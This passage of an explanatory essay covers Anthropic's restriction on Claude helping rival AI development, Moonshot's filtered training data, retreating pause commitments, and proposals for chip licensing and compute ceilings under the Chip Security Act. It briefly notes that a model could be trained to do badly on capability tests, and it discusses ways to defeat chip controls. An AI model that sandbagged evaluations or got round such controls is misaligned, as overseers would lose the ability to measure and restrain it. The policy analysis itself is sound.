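Anthropic stopped concealing the restriction but kept it in place. Willison wrote that dropping the whole category would be much better, but Anthropic has not done so. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers Fable 5.2, still lists distributed training systems, AI chip design and some low-level programming for "certain non-standard chips". Opus 5 now answers those requests instead. Lambert added a note to his article crediting the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

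### Whether the restriction is about safety or rivals

Anthropic has given several reasons for limiting help with frontier AI development. In the system card, it says it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but is unsure how severe that risk is. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to ignore those terms.

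An Anthropic spokesperson also gave national security as a reason, in a statement quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips. This reason fits the help page's mention of non-standard chips. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so a model that writes good low-level code could be very useful to Huawei.

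Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, thought Anthropic had the policy backwards. If the company wanted to slow down AI that improves AI, he argued, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stand still while the others caught up. Under Anthropic's policy, the leader keeps extending its lead.

One weakness of Howard's proposal is that some of the companies catching up might soon overtake Anthropic and have weaker safeguards. His criticism is harder to answer, because a limit that applies only to customers can slow the spread of frontier AI but does not slow the leader. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the restriction partly on grounds other than safety. He thinks Anthropic is entitled to keep competitors from using its model to build their own, even if its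 motive is partly commercial, but that hiding the limit was the serious mistake.

The two motives are hard to tell apart because both would lead to much the same restriction. Some of Anthropic's wording suggests a competitive motive. Its guide for programmers describes the flagged requests as ones that could help develop "competing AI models", and a heading in the system card calls the original throttle "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's verification programmes also cover only cybersecurity and the life sciences. If safety were the only motive, one might expect a similar programme for AI developers with good safeguards.

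The largest rivals probably lose little from the restriction because OpenAI and Google can use their own models for research, while universities and small companies have no equal substitute. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI company, told Wired that Anthropic seemed not to trust anyone else to do AI research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) that Chinese developers may find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own models with Fable.

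Chan may be too confident. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but developers there have long bought access through resellers, sometimes at a tenth of the list price. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is only about 670 exchanges per account, which suggests that such customers can be hard to identify by volume alone. The classifiers make things harder for these customers because they examine each request, whichever account sends it.

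Competition also affects this limit differently. Carmakers lost sales to Porsche by limiting their own cars, but Anthropic gains an advantage if its rivals can't use its best model against it. It also loses very little business if its estimate of 0.03% is anywhere near right. Anthropic therefore has good commercial reasons to keep the restriction, and has done so through two new versions of Fable.

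### What Moonshot left out

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of a model it released on 23 October. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal. Its predecessor scored 33%.

The new model improved on its predecessor by 48 points with the filter and would have improved by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain. The model probably learned most of its hacking ability from ordinary programming, since understanding how software works also means understanding a good deal about how it fails. To remove much more of that ability, Moonshot might have had to make the model worse at writing code, which is what most customers want it for.

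Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, which may be why it chose this method. A classifier like Fable's would have protected only the copy on Moonshot's own computers. The filter comes with every download, at no cost to the people running it, but Moonshot can't tighten it on copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic could retrain its classifier in June and apply it to every user on the day Fable returned.

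The filter doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with public weights on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. A developer can apparently give up 9.5 points on a hacking test and stay competitive. But the result gives less reason to hope that such limits will keep dangerous abilities out of public models, because the filtered model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor.

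### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have also written down what they will do if their models become dangerous. These documents set thresholds, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. They are promises about future limits, and at least two of them take competitors' actions into account.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

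Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and a rival both score 8. If the rival drops to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI would decide whether it does. The least careful developer could therefore lead the others to weaken their safeguards almost as much as it did.

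In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

In the repeated game, a limit holds because players threaten to drop it if others do. These clauses could work that way, but neither company presents its clause as a threat. Players must also be able to see what the others are doing, and outsiders can't easily tell how good a company's safeguards are. After the Amazon episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A scale like this might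 help companies agree on when a safeguard has failed. The Japanese carmakers got little such help from official power ratings, which understated the power of some engines.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities, whether or not anyone else paused. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that unilateral commitment.

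Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the world could become less safe. It said that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

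Anthropic's competitors had not made the same promise, so its position was closer to Volvo's than to the Japanese carmakers'. It had no shared limit to protect, and dropping the promise gave nobody a reason to retaliate. But a long pause could lose an AI company most of its business, while Volvo lost few customers over its speed cap. The model with a lasting first-mover advantage fits this situation fairly well. In that model, if a lead is hard to win back, holding back is unprofitable however patient a company is.

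Critics can accept all of that and still object that the promise to pause was meant for the conditions Anthropic cited when withdrawing it, with powerful models arriving and competitors close behind. If those conditions release a company from the promise, it never offered much protection. The disagreement is largely about whether a pause by a leading company would persuade governments or rivals to act, and no leading company has tried one.

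In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, among them the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

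Anthropic is not publicly known to have ever paused training under its old policy, so dropping the commitment to do so did not change any model. Four months later, the company released Fable with the strictest safeguards it had ever applied, and it has kept most of them since. These safeguards interrupt a small share of sessions and lower scores on some tests by a few points. A pause, by contrast, would have stopped Anthropic from building its next model while its rivals continued building theirs.

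The restriction on Mythos Preview falls between the two. Anthropic withheld the model from the public for about two months and lost some sales, although it could still charge the selected organisations for using it. It used the time to build the classifiers that made a public version possible. Lambert assumed that Anthropic was well into building a stronger model by the time Fable came out.

In its June post about Fable's return, Anthropic wrote that rules for frontier models should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers. European hauliers already work under this kind of arrangement. A similar law for AI could require a pause without letting a company take the lead by ignoring it, at least among the companies the law covers.

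## Proposals to build throttles into AI chips

Some researchers want AI chips to record what they compute and enforce limits on it. European inspectors can read a lorry's tachograph to find out whether the driver broke the speed limit, but nothing similar records what a data centre has computed. Under these proposals, chips would work only with a regulator's permission, or would stop when a training run reached a fixed amount of computation. Most of this has yet to be built. The US Congress is considering a milder requirement, which would check where exported chips are without slowing them down.

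### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, an AI chip runs only while it holds an unused, signed licence, much as a prepaid electricity meter supplies power only while it has credit. Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their colleagues outlined the idea in two reports in January 2024. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) then worked out a version simple enough to add to existing chips.

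Petrie's licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance. The regulator signs it with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one. The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts up, or when an allowance runs out, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks the signature. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
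3. If it finds no valid licence, it asks for one and does no computing until it gets one.
4. If the licence is valid, it permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection. Its owner could request licences by email and load them by hand.

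Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second. A meter could also count arithmetic operations, which correspond more closely to how much training a chip has done. Suppose a licence allows 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations and the chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100. The licence lasts

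2.4 × 10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 600,000 seconds,

or just under seven days.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, using 10,000 of these chips. Each chip has to do 10²² operations, which takes 289 days and 42 licences, so the developer needs 420,000 licences. If the regulator stops issuing them, the training stops within a week, unless the developer has saved some up. Petrie suggests that regulators could prevent stockpiling by asking for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

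Petrie's chip stops completely when its allowance ends. A designer could instead make it slow to a tenth of its speed, which would disrupt an honest owner less if a licence arrived late. But a smuggler could still do the work of 10,000 full-speed chips with 100,000 slowed ones.

Petrie thinks his mechanism would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, because a licensed chip only has to count its work, not recognise what the work is for.

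### A firmware update or new hardware

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year. A more secure version would need new hardware, but regulators could issue the same licences for both.

| | Firmware update | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed, as of 2024 | About a year | Two to four years |
| Chips covered | New chips, and older ones whose owners install the update | New chips only |
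| Firmware checks | The chip must already reject firmware that its maker hasn't signed | Also needed |
| Rollback protection | The chip must already refuse to return to older firmware | Also needed |
| Secure memory | Whatever the chip has to spare | Designers can add more |
| Protection from physical attack | Mostly inspections | Designers can add tamper-proofing and duplicate meters |

Older firmware also carries the maker's signature, so without rollback protection an owner could escape licensing by reinstalling an older version. Nvidia's product documents indicate that the H100 has firmware checks and rollback protection. It must therefore also have some secure memory, though Petrie could not tell how much of it was free.

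The amount of free memory on a chip affects how quickly a regulator can stop it. One of the safest places to record used licences is a set of microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them to spare. If a chip has 50 and each licence uses one, week-long licences would use them up in less than a year. To make the fuses last five years, each licence would have to cover more than five weeks, so the regulator might have to wait that long for a chip to stop. Honest owners also lose more with longer licences, because in this design switching off the chip wastes the rest of its current allowance.

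A chip without suitable memory could request fresh authorisation from the regulator each time it starts, but this would make the system more complicated.

### Flexible guarantees and ceilings on training

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a much more ambitious device. The device seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt the data, sign statements about the chip's work and enforce rules.

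If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, including the one it uses to sign its statements. It could also blow enough fuses to ruin the AI chip permanently, much as the newest locks on nuclear weapons disable the weapon. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of governments could set them by vote. The guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months, and would block the chip if it didn't. Everyone who used the chips would then depend on whoever issued the updates.

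One possible rule would cap the total computation used to train a model. Each guarantee processor would keep a count for its own chip and exchange signed totals with the others. The processors could then prove, for example, that training a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained it. They could also enforce the cap by halting training when it reached the limit.

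A ceiling works only if the count stays with the model. Otherwise a developer could train a model to just below the ceiling, save it, and continue in what looked like a new run or on older chips that lack the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule that could prevent this. Under the rule, a model could leave the device only in encrypted form, and only approved devices could decrypt it.

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on training operations would not directly limit a model's abilities. If each chip ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would have allowed V3, which was a strong model for its time. Regulators could lower the ceiling as training methods improve, but a lower ceiling would affect more developers.

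Petrie and colleagues also consider having the devices test models during training and stop the training if a model becomes too capable. A developer could defeat this by training the model to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues call preventing that "a very difficult open problem".

### Weaknesses the designers admit

Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version. An attacker might interfere with the wiring so that the meter undercounts, or disable the part that stops the chip. He expects such attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Since training a large model takes thousands, a method that unlocks one chip after weeks of work would not help much.

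But AI chips are valuable enough that an attacker could spend far more on unlocking one than a cryptocurrency miner would have spent on unlocking a gaming card, and still profit. In late October 2026, server prices in mainland China came to about 750,000 yuan per H200.

A flaw in the firmware would be worse than a physical attack, because attackers could exploit it on every chip. If the maker signs and releases a faulty version, a chip last updated before that version can install it and keep using it indefinitely. Nvidia made this kind of mistake in 2021, when it released a signed driver that switched off its mining limiter.

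Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could sign an unlimited number of licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, so that one stolen key would not be enough. The chipmaker's key needs similar protection, since a thief or a dishonest employee could use it to sign firmware that lacks the licensing mechanism.

Chips already in use would remain unrestricted unless their owners installed the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of warranties and easier access to future chips. These measures would work on a large American cloud company but would have little effect on someone with smuggled chips. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described above needs 10,000 chips, about one in 600 of the chips Nvidia was expected to make in 2026.

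Chips from makers outside the scheme would also be unrestricted. Huawei alone was expected to make enough chips in 2026 for about 75 training runs of that size at once. Petrie and colleagues expect flexible guarantees to govern only frontier AI, whose developers need far more chips than they could easily hide.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that built-in controls for disabling its chips remotely "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It pointed out that its processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It accepted features like remote wiping on phones, because they are optional and the owner controls them.

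Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. A chip with a known off switch would have been hard to sell in China, where regulators already suspected a backdoor in the H20.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, the American government's failed attempt in the 1990s to keep access to encrypted phone calls. Nvidia argues that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious people tamper with the system, and that the government's access undermined users' confidence. The second point is stronger, because the flaw Matt Blaze found did not let strangers listen in. A licensed chip could fail as Clipper did if customers could buy enough unlicensed ones.

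The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to Nvidia on behalf of the bill's supporters. It argues that a location check needs no new hardware, can't read a customer's data and can't switch off a chip. It also notes that Nvidia already offers software that lets a chip prove its configuration to a remote party. This is a reasonable defence of location checks, but not of offline licensing, whose purpose is to stop chips.

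Offline licensing avoids one danger that Nvidia describes. The chip only reads files that its owner supplies, so a hacker cannot send it a remote stop command. But if an attack or a mistake prevented the regulator from issuing licences, chips around the world would stop as their allowances ran out. Owners could keep a few spare licences for such an emergency, although each one would also delay a deliberate shutdown. Many of the machines on Nvidia's list, such as medical scanners and game consoles, would probably be unaffected because the proposals target chips for large-scale AI.

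### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill concerns where chips are and would not limit their performance.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in Singapore, for example, could send a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own key and sends back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't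 travel faster than light.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and that prototypes already run on H100s. The method relies on the chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip to China.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

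#### The limit on kill switches

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) has moved away from throttles since its introduction. The original text ordered a study of further mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that these could include a kill switch or deliberately reduced performance.

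A June 2026 version, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), added the restriction that nothing in it would direct the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also would not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

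The June wording only prevents anyone from reading the bill as an order to require kill switches. It doesn't ban them, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. Supporters of the bill have overstated this restriction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, referring to similar wording, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action (2026) says it ensures that the mechanisms won't affect how chips function.

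The June version would also let exporters comply without any electronic check. The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections, or statements from a reliable American company that it still controls the chips. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections could be announced in advance, which would give a smuggler time to prepare.

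#### Its place in the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By July, senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it includes language from the Chip Security Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips but does not mention the restriction on kill switches, so it is uncertain whether the June wording survived the negotiations.

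Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Congress therefore seems to prefer withholding the best chips and tracking the others over allowing sales of chips with throttles.

### Whether shared throttles would ease competition

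Petrie and colleagues argue for flexible guarantees mainly by pointing to rivalry between countries. A government may be willing to restrain its AI developers, but only if it can be sure its rivals are doing the same. Ordinary inspections could provide that assurance, but they might expose military and commercial secrets, and the major powers are unlikely to agree on an inspector they all trust. Petrie and colleagues want the chips to provide it instead, using an open design that every government can examine.

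In the repeated game described earlier, verification makes a shared limit easier to keep because rivals notice a breach sooner. But verification is not enough if the first player to break the limit gains a lasting lead. A chip that could not run past the limit would prevent that lead. The case for enforcing limits in hardware is therefore strongest where a short head start matters most.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a way for countries to lose less by holding back. A country with a leading model could let a rival run the model on sealed chips in the rival's own data centres. The rival could use the model but not copy or alter it, and would have less reason to race to build its own.

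Chipmakers might gain sales by adding a built-in limit, whereas most of the makers described earlier could hope to win customers by dropping one. Petrie suggests that governments could let chipmakers sell licensed chips to customers who can't currently buy any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that location checks could allow more exports to countries where the US government now worries about smuggling.

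One serious objection is that whoever controls the licences would have enormous power. A government could use them to favour its own companies, punish critics or cut off another country during a dispute. Requiring several governments to agree would make abuse harder, but any group large enough to block a vote could then delay an urgent change. Petrie and colleagues list possible protections, including irrevocable permission for certain kinds of work. That would protect ordinary users if governments could agree in advance which kinds of work were safe.

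Countries that distrust the scheme could also stay out of it. China, which objected to alleged location tracking in the H20, would probably object even more to a chip that needed regular permission from Washington. It might accept a jointly controlled design, but would then have to trust the factories that made the chips. Petrie and colleagues recognise that all parties would need to monitor the supply chain.

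If a large country stayed out and made enough chips of its own, the limit would again put those who accepted it at a disadvantage. The June version of the Chip Security Act includes a waiver for a similar problem with location checks. The Commerce Department would compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and the department's other export-control powers had failed to deal with large numbers of untracked foreign chips. The waiver would also have to serve national security, and Congress would get 30 days' notice.
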